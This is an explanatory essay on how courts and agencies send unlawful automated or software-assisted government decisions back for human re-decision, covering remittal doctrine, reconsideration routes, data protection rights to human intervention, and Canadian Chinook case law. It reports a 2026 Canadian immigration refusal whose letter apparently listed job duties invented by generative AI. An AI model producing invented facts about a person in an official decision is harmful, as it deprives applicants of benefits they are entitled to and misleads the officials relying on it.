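# Sending unlawful automated government decisions back for human re-decision

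## What it means to send a decision back to a person

Government agencies decide individual cases in enormous numbers: who gets a visa, who keeps a housing subsidy, who has to pay money back. Software now does some of that work. When an applicant challenges one of these decisions and a court finds it unlawful, the court rarely hands over the visa or the subsidy itself. It cancels the decision and returns the case to the agency, which has to decide again. If software produced the first decision, the applicant will usually want a human being to make the second. ("Applicant" here means anyone whose claim, permit, debt or registration an agency has decided, including people who lose something they already had.)

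Courts developed the remedy of sending an unlawful decision back to be made again while supervising human officials, before governments automated such decisions, and some legislatures have added little since. New Zealand has no overarching law on how its agencies should use automated decision-making, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The Law Commission of England and Wales sees a similar gap there and says judicial review is not well suited to scrutinising automated decisions, in a passage quoted by Local Government Lawyer. The register described in the Public Law Project's *public law litigation in the automated state* listed 55 automated tools in British administrative decision-making as of 2025, though it may be incomplete because an outside charity can list only the tools it has heard of.

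### What the software does

People use "automated decision-making" for different things. The New Zealand commission applies it to technology that assists a decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes processes that produce a decision directly and those that produce information for a human decision-maker. It contrasts this with the European Union's data protection law, which reserves its higher standards for solely automated decisions. Narrower terms help here, because asking a person to decide "again" makes sense only if we know whether a person decided the first time.

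An automated decision, in the narrow sense, is one that software produces with no person deciding the individual case. For example, a program might calculate a tenant's rental subsidy and issue the figure. Cobbe and her co-authors mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how such a system calculated subsidies, because a third party owned it and intellectual property rights protected it.

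A decision-support tool leaves the formal decision to an official but provides material to help make it, such as a score, a summary or a draft. Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, reports in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that British local authorities have used algorithms this way in children's social care.

Sorting tools are decision-support tools used earlier in the process, to choose which cases get a closer look. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used one to pick which claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, to investigate. A sorting tool doesn't formally decide cases, but it can strongly affect the results. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, had a "visa streaming" tool that gave entry applications a risk rating, and Sales notes that the ratings significantly affected outcomes.

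### The car that belonged to someone else

An invented case shows how the same mistake can pass through each kind of software. Ms Tolley has lost her job and applies for a benefit that the agency pays only to people with less than $10,000 in assets. She declares $7,500 in savings and no car. The agency's software searches the national vehicle register for each applicant's name and date of birth. For Ms Tolley, it finds a matching owner of a $4,000 car, adds the car's value to her savings, and gets a total of $11,500. The refusal letter gives the total and the limit but does not mention a car.

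The benefit also has a limit on household income. Ms Tolley shares a flat with her brother, whose wages may count towards that income. Nobody has checked whether they do, because the claim had already failed on assets.

If the program generates and posts the refusal without any official opening the file, the decision is automated. If it warns an official about an undeclared vehicle and proposes a refusal, which the official signs, the program is a decision-support tool. In a third case, the match only moves Ms Tolley's file into a fraud team's queue, where an investigator finds the same car on the same register and refuses the claim. She gets the same letter in all three cases, so she cannot tell from it which one happened.

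### Lawfulness and merits

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a decision was lawful. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, an official guide for England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to the way a public body reached its decision, rather than to whether the conclusion was right. Sales summarises the main grounds as an error in the procedure, a decision beyond the legal limits of the power, and a decision outside the range of reasonable responses. Ms Tolley could argue that the agency never told her about the car and so gave her no chance to answer, or that no reasonable agency would treat a shared name and birthday as proof of ownership. She would be unlikely to succeed by arguing only that she is poor and ought to have the money.

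That argument belongs in a merits appeal, where a tribunal may decide the case afresh and replace the agency's decision with its own. The tribunal could examine the car's papers, see that they name another woman, take evidence about the brother's wages and award the benefit. Whether such an appeal exists depends on the legislation governing the benefit or visa.

What a statute calls an "appeal", though, can be much less than a fresh decision. Canadian statutes sometimes give an appeal to a court. Under the leading Supreme Court ruling, *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), judges hearing such appeals correct errors of law but disturb findings of fact only for a "palpable and overriding error".

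### Why courts send the decision back

The main reason for sending a decision back is constitutional. A legislature that creates a benefit also chooses who will decide claims for it, and it has usually chosen an agency. In *Vavilov*, the judges reasoned that because the legislature entrusted the matter to the administrative decision-maker and not to the court, a court that cannot uphold an unreasonable decision should most often return it. American law has the same starting point, called the ordinary remand rule. In *INS v. Orlando Ventura* (2002), an asylum case, the US Supreme Court reasoned that the agency could apply its expertise, evaluate the evidence and make the initial determination. Four years later, in *Gonzales v. Thomas*, the Court found that an appeals court had made an obvious legal error by ruling that a family could count as a persecuted "social group" without first sending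 that question to the agency.

The second reason for remittal is expertise. A benefits agency settles questions about household income every day and a judge seldom does, so it seems sensible to let the agency decide first. But if a program refused Ms Tolley and no official opened her file, remittal would be the first time anyone applied that expertise to her case, provided that a person makes the new decision.

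A reviewing court may also lack the facts it needs to make the decision itself. *The Ordinary Remand Rule* (Walker, 2014) describes the prevailing American view that review is confined to the record, meaning the material that was before the agency, so the court takes no evidence of its own. English judges can hear witnesses in judicial review but rarely do, since the disputes are generally about law. Ms Tolley's record would contain her form, the match and the letter, but nothing about her brother's wages, so a judge who awarded the benefit on that record would be guessing about the second condition.

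The rule can also protect the person who is challenging the decision. In *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), a banking regulator had removed a former bank chief from office, barred him from the industry and imposed $125,000 in penalties. An appeals court found two legal errors in the regulator's reasoning, one about what counts as causing a loss and one about which losses counted, but upheld the sanctions because, in its own view, the evidence supported them. The US Supreme Court reversed. The regulator had discretion over whether to punish him and how severely, and a court may not uphold an agency's decision for reasons the agency never adopted. Under that principle, the agency that refused Ms Tolley could not defend its decision by arguing for the first time in court that her brother's wages would have disqualified her.

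English law is less strict on this point. The *Senior Courts Act 1981* requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it appears highly likely that the applicant's outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. A court in London could therefore refuse her a remedy because of the evidence about the brother.

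Another argument for sending decisions back is that it may improve the agency's later decisions. Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework IV*, a commentary on the Canadian ruling, argues that officials learn to get decisions right the first time if courts routinely return bad ones, and may take their responsibilities less seriously if courts repair the decisions themselves. The commentary offers no data for this prediction, which concerns human officials, and an agency that saves a lot by automating refusals may not mind much if a few files come back. The commentary also criticizes the Canadian judges for overlooking the rights of people who have gone without benefits they are entitled to, and who have to wait while the agency learns.

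Courts sometimes make the decision themselves, mainly where only one outcome is possible. Joanne Murray, a Canadian public law scholar, finds that Canadian courts have been active in doing this since *Vavilov*.

All of these arguments favour returning the case to the agency, but none of them alone requires the agency to have a person make the new decision. Sales goes further, suggesting that where a public body cannot explain how its system worked, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to retake it. He is describing what courts may need to do in future, so an ordinary order to reconsider may not entitle an applicant to a human decision.

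### The vocabulary in three countries

Lawyers in England, the United States and Canada have different words for much the same steps.

| Term and meaning | England and Wales | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside: cancel a decision's legal effect | quash | vacate (noun: vacatur) | quash, set aside |
| Remit: send the matter back to the agency | remit | remand | remit, send back |
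| Redetermination: the agency's new decision after remittal | fresh decision, reconsideration | decision on remand | redetermination, reconsideration |
| Reopening: the agency's return to its own finished decision | administrative review, reconsideration | reopening, reconsideration | reopening, reconsideration |
| Substituted decision: one that a court or tribunal makes in the agency's place | substituted decision | reversal without remand | substituted decision |

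"Reconsideration" can mean a second look that the agency takes at the applicant's request or one that a court orders. When a court orders it, the agency has to follow the court's ruling.

Setting aside a decision and remitting it are separate steps, though they usually come together. In England, when the High Court quashes a decision, it may "in addition" remit the matter with a direction to decide it in accordance with the court's findings. Sometimes quashing is enough. Alexander Vavilov held a certificate of Canadian citizenship until an official cancelled it. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order quashing the cancellation and saw no purpose in remitting the matter. Administrative Law Matters argues that there was nothing to remit, because quashing the cancellation made the certificate valid again. Ms Tolley is in a worse position because she never had the benefit, so quashing the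 refusal leaves her with an undecided claim. If the agency had been paying her and stopped because of the car, she would be in the same position as Vavilov.

### From the refusal to the second decision

The order of the stages varies between countries and between benefits, but a case that goes the whole way passes through most of these.

1. The agency refuses the claim, and time starts to run. In Canada a person whose refugee claim fails has 15 days to apply to the Federal Court, according to the Government of Canada's *Apply to the Federal Court of Canada for judicial review*. In England the ordinary limit for judicial review is three months, and applicants must act promptly even within it. Sales thinks courts should extend the time more readily for automated decisions, since an outsider may need longer than that to find out how a system works.
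2. The applicant asks the agency to reopen. An official may check the register, see the mistake and pay. An official may also rerun the match and confirm the refusal. These internal reviews settle thousands of cases and can be a precondition for going to a tribunal, as the Law Commission explains in Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to consider reforms to administrative review procedures*.
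3. If the legislation provides a merits appeal, the tribunal may decide the claim itself, and the applicant may never need judicial review.
4. Otherwise she asks a court for permission to bring judicial review, which Canadians call leave. The court may refuse, and the case then normally ends. The agency may also give way at this point and offer a new decision.
5. At the full hearing the court upholds the decision or finds it unlawful. Even an unlawful decision may survive if the court withholds a remedy.
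6. The court makes its order, which may include directions, meaning binding instructions on how the agency must decide the second time. They may be thinner than the applicant hoped. In July 2026 the High Court in London quashed a refusal to move a prisoner to an open prison but would not order a fresh decision within 21 days, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Goldsmith: High Court declines to compel fresh open-prison decision before Parole Board review*.
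7. The agency makes its redetermination. A different person may have to make it: when a Canadian court quashes a citizenship judge's decision, the matter usually goes to another citizenship judge, according to the Government of Canada's *Judicial review of a citizenship decision*.

The first decision may continue to have effects during this process. In Canada, a refugee claimant who challenges a ruling of the Refugee Appeal Division can stay in the country until the court decides, but one who challenges a ruling of the Refugee Protection Division may have to leave before then.

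### A lawful decision may be another refusal

Suppose Ms Tolley wins. The court sets aside the refusal because the agency never told her about the car, and it sends the claim back to be decided again. An official removes the car from the calculation and finds $7,500 in assets, well under the limit. The official then turns to household income, asks for the brother's payslips, gives Ms Tolley a chance to comment, and refuses the claim again after concluding that his wages count and put the household over the ceiling. If the official has read the rules correctly, this second refusal is lawful and complies with the court's order, which required only a new decision made according to law.

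The person who decides again may reach the same result. The Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the decision-maker "may arrive at the same, or a different, outcome". The Government of Canada warns refugee claimants that the return of a case does not mean the original decision will be reversed. The English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says that the public body may make the same decision again, as long as it does so lawfully.

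A second refusal can also be unlawful. If the official reruns the match, sees the same car and signs the refusal, Ms Tolley has not received what the court ordered, and she can go back to court. The Canadian judges had this danger in mind when they warned against an "endless merry-go-round" of reviews and reconsiderations. A lawful refusal would look the same to her but give her no ground for complaint.

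The agency owes her a lawful new decision, but she wants a favourable one, soon enough to pay the rent, and she wants the lost months made good. Even if the agency awards the benefit, the award might not cover those months. In England, the High Court can award damages in a judicial review only if she would have won them in an ordinary lawsuit, and the unlawfulness of the refusal is not by itself grounds for such a lawsuit.

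## Asking the agency to reopen its own decision

Ms Tolley's cheapest remedy is to write to the agency. If she can work out that it has counted someone else's car, she can explain that she has never owned one and ask it to reconsider. Depending on the country and the benefit, she may have up to four ways to get the decision reviewed without going to court: an informal request, an internal review under a statute, a data protection right to have a person intervene, and an appeal to a tribunal. They differ most in what the reviewer can and must do about a wrong result.

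### Informal reconsideration

The old doctrine of *functus officio* holds that an official who has made a final decision has used up the power to make it. Read strictly, it would rule out reopening a decision. But Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the doctrine does not automatically prevent reconsideration. The federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), cites that ruling in its staff guidance, *Reconsideration after refusal*.

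Under the guidance, any refused applicant may ask for the decision to be reopened, and an officer must consider the request. The officer should reconsider the decision only in "exceptional cases", and the applicant must show that theirs qualifies. Disagreeing with the refusal is not enough. The guidance sets no deadline for the request or the reply. An officer who reopens the file can replace the refusal with an approval.

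IRCC also tells its offices to return requests to the original decision-maker when possible. That makes sense for an ordinary slip, since the officer already knows the file. It looks less sensible if the officer approved a software error, because the person who missed the error now has to find it.

### Canada's two-step test

Canadian judges treat reconsideration as two decisions. The officer first decides whether there is enough evidence to reopen the file and then, if the officer reopens it, whether to rescind the refusal and decide in the applicant's favour. Justice Lafrenière set out the test this way in the Federal Court's *Amir Rasheed and The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025). An officer owes the applicant more at the second step than at the first.

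Rasheed had applied for permanent residence through Express Entry, a Canadian immigration programme for skilled workers, and attached the wrong report on his education. An officer refused him on August 29, 2024. The same day, he submitted the right report, explained the mix-up and asked for reconsideration. The officer refused him again on September 4, writing that "a thorough re-examination of your application has taken place".

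The government lost the case because of that sentence. The judge reasoned that an officer who had re-examined the application must have opened the file, and so could no longer ignore the explanation. The officer had only repeated that the required report was missing, which the judge called circular. The judge accepted that the officer could have declined to reopen the application on the ground that the department had made no error. Rasheed's lawyer conceded that the original refusal was correct. An agency's response to a request for reconsideration can therefore be unlawful even if its original decision was lawful.

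A judgment from the following day limits how safely an officer can write a short letter by leaving the file closed. The applicant in the Federal Court's *Ifzal Ahmad and The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025) was a Pakistani refugee living in Papua New Guinea whom private sponsors wanted to bring to Canada. IRCC refused him in May 2023, citing contradictions between his form and his interview. Six months later his lawyer asked for reconsideration, mainly on the grounds that the contradictions did not exist and that his sponsor had misled him by describing the interview as an informal talk about biographical details. The officer recorded in the notes that there was no error of fact or law and that "the principles of procedural fairness were followed".

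Justice Pallotta found that this officer had stopped at the first step, and she rejected Ahmad's argument that the officer had to fully assess all his new evidence at that step. But the officer did have to consider Ahmad's reasons for wanting the file reopened, and had not answered one of the two central ones, which concerned the sponsor. Government lawyers offered the court good arguments for dismissing that reason, but the judge would not use them because the officer had not given them.

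Both men won, but the court only sent each request to reopen to a different officer for a new decision. Ahmad's new officer may still decline to reopen, as long as the reasons address his arguments. Ahmad had waited almost 21 months for the court's ruling.

Neither case involved AI, but the test fits fairly well when a refusal contains an invented fact. The applicant would mainly argue that the agency had described somebody else, and a stock reply from the agency that it found no error in the file would not answer that argument.

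### Kémy Adé's refusal

In late February 2026, IRCC refused an application for permanent residence from Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was a postdoctoral fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. The refusal letter said that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed, and listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. She had never done this work or put it in her application, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application after AI reviewer claims mismatched job* (2026), which retells the Toronto Star's report.

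The letter had a disclaimer at the bottom about generative AI, software that composes new text. The Star believed it was the first time the department had expressly acknowledged using such software in an immigration refusal. The disclaimer stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision, according to the newspaper's description quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot.

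Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not understand how any human could have made the decision. He believed the software had hallucinated her job description, meaning it had made up plausible text. He asked IRCC to reconsider, and the department reopened the file within about a month of the refusal.

IRCC's position was that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making. This is consistent with the disclaimer if IRCC treats summarising a file as separate from deciding it, and its own papers suggest that it does. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note from the same month, rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications" but lists "creating summaries" among the department's uses for it. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* classes summaries as administrative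 tasks outside the decision-making process. This distinction is hard to defend, because an officer who refuses an applicant after reading a summary that describes the wrong job has personally made the decision, but the summary caused the error.

The software may not have been at fault. Vukelic said he would love to see what the officer saw, and without that an outsider cannot rule out a simpler mistake, such as an officer pasting in text from another applicant's file. The cause made no difference to the request to reopen, because Adé only had to compare the letter with her application.

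The case reached Parliament on April 14, when a senator asked what guarantees there were against AI mistakes in immigration files. The government's representative, Pierre Moreau, answered that AI sorted files but made no final decisions (Senate of Canada, *Question Period*, 2026). When the senator asked whether faulty sorting could mean that no human ever reviewed a file, Moreau replied that "they are not triaging people". IRCC's briefing note, however, describes triage of applications at length.

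Adé's result is less clear. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column from April, reports the reopening but no new decision. *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a later news report by Jagannathan, mentions the case but gives no outcome either. The published accounts establish that she got a second look, but not whether she got permanent residence.

### Internal review under a statute

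Adé depended on an officer's discretion. Some statutes instead give the applicant a right to a review, with a deadline and a duty to answer. Britain's Universal Credit has such a review, called mandatory reconsideration. A claimant may ask for it on any ground within one month of the decision, without having to show that the case is exceptional. Officials can accept a late request for up to a year after that if there is a good reason for the delay.

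The reviewer can replace the decision. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a revised decision normally takes effect from the date of the original one. A claimant in Ms Tolley's position would therefore receive payments for the missing months as well as future payments, which is more than many court orders achieve.

However, the Act does not guarantee a human reviewer. It allows a computer to make decisions that the law assigns to the minister, as long as an official is responsible for running it, and it makes no exception for revisions. A benefits agency could in principle use software to respond to a complaint about an automated decision. An applicant who wants a person to review the decision has to rely on data protection law.

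### The right to human intervention

The best-known version of this right is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The article permits these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. Paragraph 3 requires safeguards, including at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" (the body that decides how to use the data). The person may also put their point of view and contest the decision. The controller has to respond to a request within one month, but can take two more in complicated cases.

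Paragraph 3 applies only to the contract and consent grounds. Public agencies mostly automate under the third ground, authorisation by law, for which the GDPR leaves the authorising law to lay down "suitable measures". The regulation's preamble mentions human intervention as one such measure, but a preamble is not binding by itself. Someone whose benefit a program has stopped may therefore lack the right to human intervention that paragraph 3 gives a bank customer, and have to rely on whatever protection their national parliament enacted.

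The word "solely" excludes even more people. Ms Tolley would have the right if the program posted the refusal by itself, but probably not if an official signed it. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this limit in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Adé would have faced the same obstacle in Europe, since IRCC insists that an officer made the decision. The second decision, like the first, raises the question of what counts as real human involvement.

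The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology law. The proposal would replace the article's opening right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. It would keep the right to human intervention in paragraph 3. The law firm Steptoe, in *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, judges that the amendments would significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decisions. The campaign group Liberties lists automated welfare decisions among its main concerns about the package.

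The change has moved slowly. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to the member states in February. Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for the file, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Parliament was still working on the data protection part of the package when negotiators settled the part on AI regulation that May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The existing wording applies until both institutions adopt a text.

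Britain has already rewritten its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".
- Article 22B restricts such decisions where they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.
- Article 22C lists the safeguards. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
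- Article 22D lets a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and add detail to the safeguards.

The new articles allow more automation than the old one did, because an organisation no longer needs one of three special grounds for decisions that don't involve sensitive data. Their safeguards apply even when a statute authorised the decision, which is an advantage over the EU text for people dealing with government. But they are vaguer about the result than the earlier British rule for decisions authorised by law, which gave a person one month to ask the controller either to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. "Human intervention" in the new articles could mean as much as that, or it could mean that an official reads the complaint and leaves the refusal in place.

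Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) is even weaker. Article 20 entitles people to request "review" of decisions that affect their interests and rest solely on automated processing. The 2018 version required a natural person to do the review. A government measure removed that requirement, and when Congress tried to restore it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. The article still requires the controller to explain its criteria on request, subject to commercial secrecy. But the controller may use another program for the review, and if that program searched the same register for Ms Tolley's name and birthday, it would find the same car.

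Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which IRCC describes as central to its approach, is by contrast an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. It covers tools that help officials decide as well as those that decide alone. It requires departments to tell clients about any applicable options for challenging a decision, but it creates no new ones. A department that classes its summaries as office work may also conclude that the directive does not cover them.

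### A merits appeal

A tribunal hearing a merits appeal can replace a wrong decision with the right one, which none of these laws compels an agency to do. After mandatory reconsideration, a Universal Credit claimant has one month from the result to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body. The tribunal considers the claimant's circumstances at the time of the original decision, so Ms Tolley could prove that she had no car then but could not rely on her brother having moved out since.

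The tribunal would ask how much she owned and decide accordingly. She would not need to show that software caused the error, or even that any software was used.

Many applicants have no such appeal. In Canada, someone who sponsors a relative can usually appeal a refusal to the Immigration Appeal Division, which may substitute its own decision. A skilled worker like Adé cannot, and if the department had declined to reopen her file, she would have had to go to the Federal Court.

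### Who has to find the mistake

The applicant has to start all of these routes. Moving2Canada, an advice site for immigrants, objects in its discussion of the Adé case that the person refused often has to identify and correct the error. An agency can refuse thousands of people with one faulty rule, and each of them has to discover the fault separately.

The objection is strongest when the person cannot see the error. Adé's letter happened to list the false duties, but Ms Tolley's gave only a total, and a person whom a sorting tool has marked as risky may receive no clue at all. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer whom Jagannathan interviewed, says there is no formal mechanism for challenging such a classification. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, told Jagannathan that she had seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Karas (2026),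 in *AI and accountability*, observes that even in court, applicants must show how the technology affected the decision and often cannot get the information to do so.

Agencies could lighten the burden by disclosing more. IRCC reported in *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025) that it has sent officers' notes with some temporary residence refusals since July 2025. The Canadian Bar Association's *Law, Technology, and Accountability* goes further and proposes amending the immigration statute to include rights to file information and meaningful recourse. It also proposes an ombudsperson who would investigate systemic problems but not hear individual appeals.

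The counterargument is that a request costs little and brings a quick answer. The limited evidence available supports the claim about speed. Rasheed had his answer in six days and Ahmad in about a month. In another Federal Court case, IRCC took 16 days to answer a request about an application it had rejected as incomplete. By contrast, people filed more than 28,000 immigration cases in that court in 2025, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, and a judge may take a year or more to reach one.

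But all three of those quick answers were refusals. Court files are a biased sample, since people whose requests succeed have no reason to sue, but they show that a fast reply can come from an officer who has not engaged with the request. Some agencies may also pay attention only when an applicant challenges a refusal. Gabrielle Thiboutot, a Quebec immigration litigator, says in Droit-inc's *Du litige en immigration à l'engagement humanitaire* (2026) that many cases settle without a hearing, but only after such a challenge. To her, the government seems to be waiting to see who will contest its decisions.

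On balance, the cheap routes are worth keeping for errors that the applicant can see and prove from papers already on file, as in Adé's case. They offer very little help with hidden errors, and it seems wrong for an agency to treat the absence of complaints as evidence that its software works.

### Choosing a route

| Route and example | Who may use it | What triggers it | Time limit | Can the reviewer replace the decision? |
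|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal reconsideration: Canadian immigration | Any refused applicant | A request showing an exceptional case | None in the staff guidance | Yes, after agreeing to reopen |
| Internal review: Universal Credit | The claimant | Any disagreement | One month, or up to 13 with good reason | Yes |
| Human intervention: EU, Article 22(3) | A person subject to a solely automated decision under a contract or by consent | A request | None for asking; one month to answer, extendable by two | Yes, but need not |
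| Human intervention: UK, Article 22C | A person subject to any significant, solely automated decision | A request | None for asking in the article itself | Yes, but need not |
| Merits appeal: Universal Credit | A claimant who has had the internal review | Disagreement with its result | One month from that result | Yes |

Where a merits appeal exists, it is usually the best of these options, and the internal review is worth doing promptly because it may be the only route to that appeal. A data protection request can run alongside them and may reveal whether a person was involved in the decision at all, which the applicant will want to know before any court case. But relying on that request alone is risky, because asking for human intervention does not extend the deadline for an appeal.

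The same problem is worse with informal reconsideration, because the applicant may wait on a process that seems friendly while the time for going to court runs out. The 15-day limit for failed refugee claims also covers other immigration decisions made inside Canada, and the limit for decisions made abroad is 60 days. A pending request to reconsider does not pause either limit. In the case of the incomplete application, IRCC rejected the application on October 10, 2024, received the request to reconsider on October 13 and refused the request on October 29. If the 15-day limit applied from the rejection, it expired on October 25. The applicant filed two court cases on November 6, one against the rejection and one against the refusal to reconsider. A judge can extend the time, but an applicant who files against the original refusal at once, and asks for reconsideration the same week, does not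 need an extension.

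## Showing a court that automation made the decision unlawful

A court sends a decision back only after finding a legal fault in it. Applicants who suspect that software was involved tend to look for the fault there, but in the Canadian cases below they lost on that point. The applicants who won showed that the agency's reasons did not match the documents on file. That argument works the same way whether a program or an official wrote the reasons.

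### The Chinook tool

The Canadian cases concern Chinook, an Excel-based tool that the Federal Court described in *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). IRCC developed it in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of applications for temporary visas and permits. It displays information from the department's main case system in columns for the officer, who can open the application itself at the same time. A separate module offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. Chinook is therefore a decision-support tool, and Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* doubts that it counts as AI.

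### Attacking the tool itself

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, wanted a work permit to start an elevator business in British Columbia. An officer refused him in March 2022, noting among other things that his business plan projected profits of more than $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that AI had produced the decision, and that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

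Justice Brown of the Federal Court dismissed *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but the evidence was that an officer had made the decision. The court had to decide whether that decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

The judge treated AI as irrelevant and did not examine whether it had worked well, so a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), overstated the ruling by presenting it as affirming AI assistance in administrative decisions. The judge had little to examine because, according to the Toronto lawyer Prehar in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and the government had not rebutted Haghshenas's claims about it. Prehar believes the government chose to fight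 this challenge as a test case after settling many earlier ones involving Chinook. If he is right, the published rulings may make such challenges look weaker than they are.

Haghshenas's lawyer also acted for Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner who wanted to open a Pakistani restaurant in Georgina, Ontario. Raja argued that Chinook pulls information from many applications at once and generates notes in a fraction of the usual time, so nobody had properly assessed his application. In the Federal Court's *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Ahmed did not rule out this kind of argument but wanted evidence that the tool had caused unfairness in this case, and Raja had none.

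The officer had misread Raja's file. The notes said his company's papers did not list him as a director, but they did. The judge called this a minor error because the officer had other reasons for refusing the permit. An officer working from a summary might make this sort of mistake, but nobody had connected it to Chinook, and the refusal could stand without it.

### Reasons that do not fit the file

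In June 2023 Justice Grammond decided two Chinook cases within a week, and both applicants won. One of them, Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer from Iran, had applied to study for an MBA. The officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that the judge thought came from Chinook. He accepted the use of stock sentences, but he had to be satisfied that the officer had thought about the facts of Safarian's case.

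The notes also made three specific criticisms: Safarian's first degree was in another field, he had held the same job for seven years, and his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a raise. In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court judge called these reasons "devoid of logic". People often take an MBA after a degree in something else, and it made no sense to discount a promised promotion because the letter left out the salary. At the hearing, the government's lawyer made a better argument, that the duties of the promised job seemed to match Safarian's current ones almost word for word, but the judge would not rely on it because the officer had not mentioned it.

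Kimia Khosravi had trained as an engineer, become a tour guide, and planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. She applied for a diploma in hotel and tourism management. The officer dealt with her study plan in three stock sentences, which said the course was below her earlier academic level, redundant, and too expensive. The judge inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked the boxes that matched them, and overlooked her reason for applying, which was the hotel.

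In *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court judge did not know whether Chinook was responsible. But he warned that using a tool does not relieve officers of the duty to consider the whole application, and that a decision may well be unreasonable if the tool gives them a "truncated vision" of the file.

Later judges have used the same test. In Mr Shaikh's case, a Federal Court judge refused to accept that the reasons were merely less robust than they could have been, because they contained no analysis and one statement contradicted the evidence. In Ms Rezvani Gilkolaei's case, another Federal Court judge explained that stock wording may be inadequate if it overlooks significant evidence for the opposite conclusion.

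Ms Tolley could make a similar argument even though her letter does not mention a car. She declared $7,500, the letter says $11,500, and the agency has given no reason for the difference. She would not need to know where the extra $4,000 came from.

Safarian and Khosravi each got a new decision from a different officer. But with this approach, the court never found out whether Chinook narrows what officers see, so the next applicant may get the same three sentences.

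### Mehrara's half-victory

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyer challenged both the officer's reasons and the use of the tool. Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had applied to study management in Canada. The officer could not see why she would study while she was self-employed and had a business to maintain. She had explained in her study plan that the pandemic had halted her production business and that she wanted the skills to start another. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer's findings contradicted this evidence.

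The applicant lost every argument she made about Chinook. Her lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, argued that the tool had "fettered" the officer, meaning it had taken away the independent judgment the law expects of an officer. As evidence, the lawyer pointed out that the officer had not produced Chinook's user manuals and that the officer's affidavit resembled one from another case. She also estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the file. The judge called all this speculative.

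She also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers have considered all the evidence. The judge kept the presumption, although Mehrara had overcome it, and noted that an applicant can do so fairly easily when the officer's reasons leave out something important.

Her remaining argument was that the record was incomplete without three kinds of Chinook material:

- **Working notes** are an officer's temporary reminders, which a user manual compares to sticky notes. The judge thought the final reasons superseded them.
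- **Risk indicators** warn officers about trends that the department has detected. The system had flagged none in Mehrara's file, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.
- **The spreadsheet** arranged information that, apart from the working notes, was already in the department's main system.

The judge found none of this relevant to her case, because the error he had identified had no connection to the tool. But at the end of each day the department was deleting everything Chinook had generated, and he thought this "may not reflect best practice". He warned that in another case, particularly one with risk indicators, he might not find the record complete.

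### A ruling that seems not to exist

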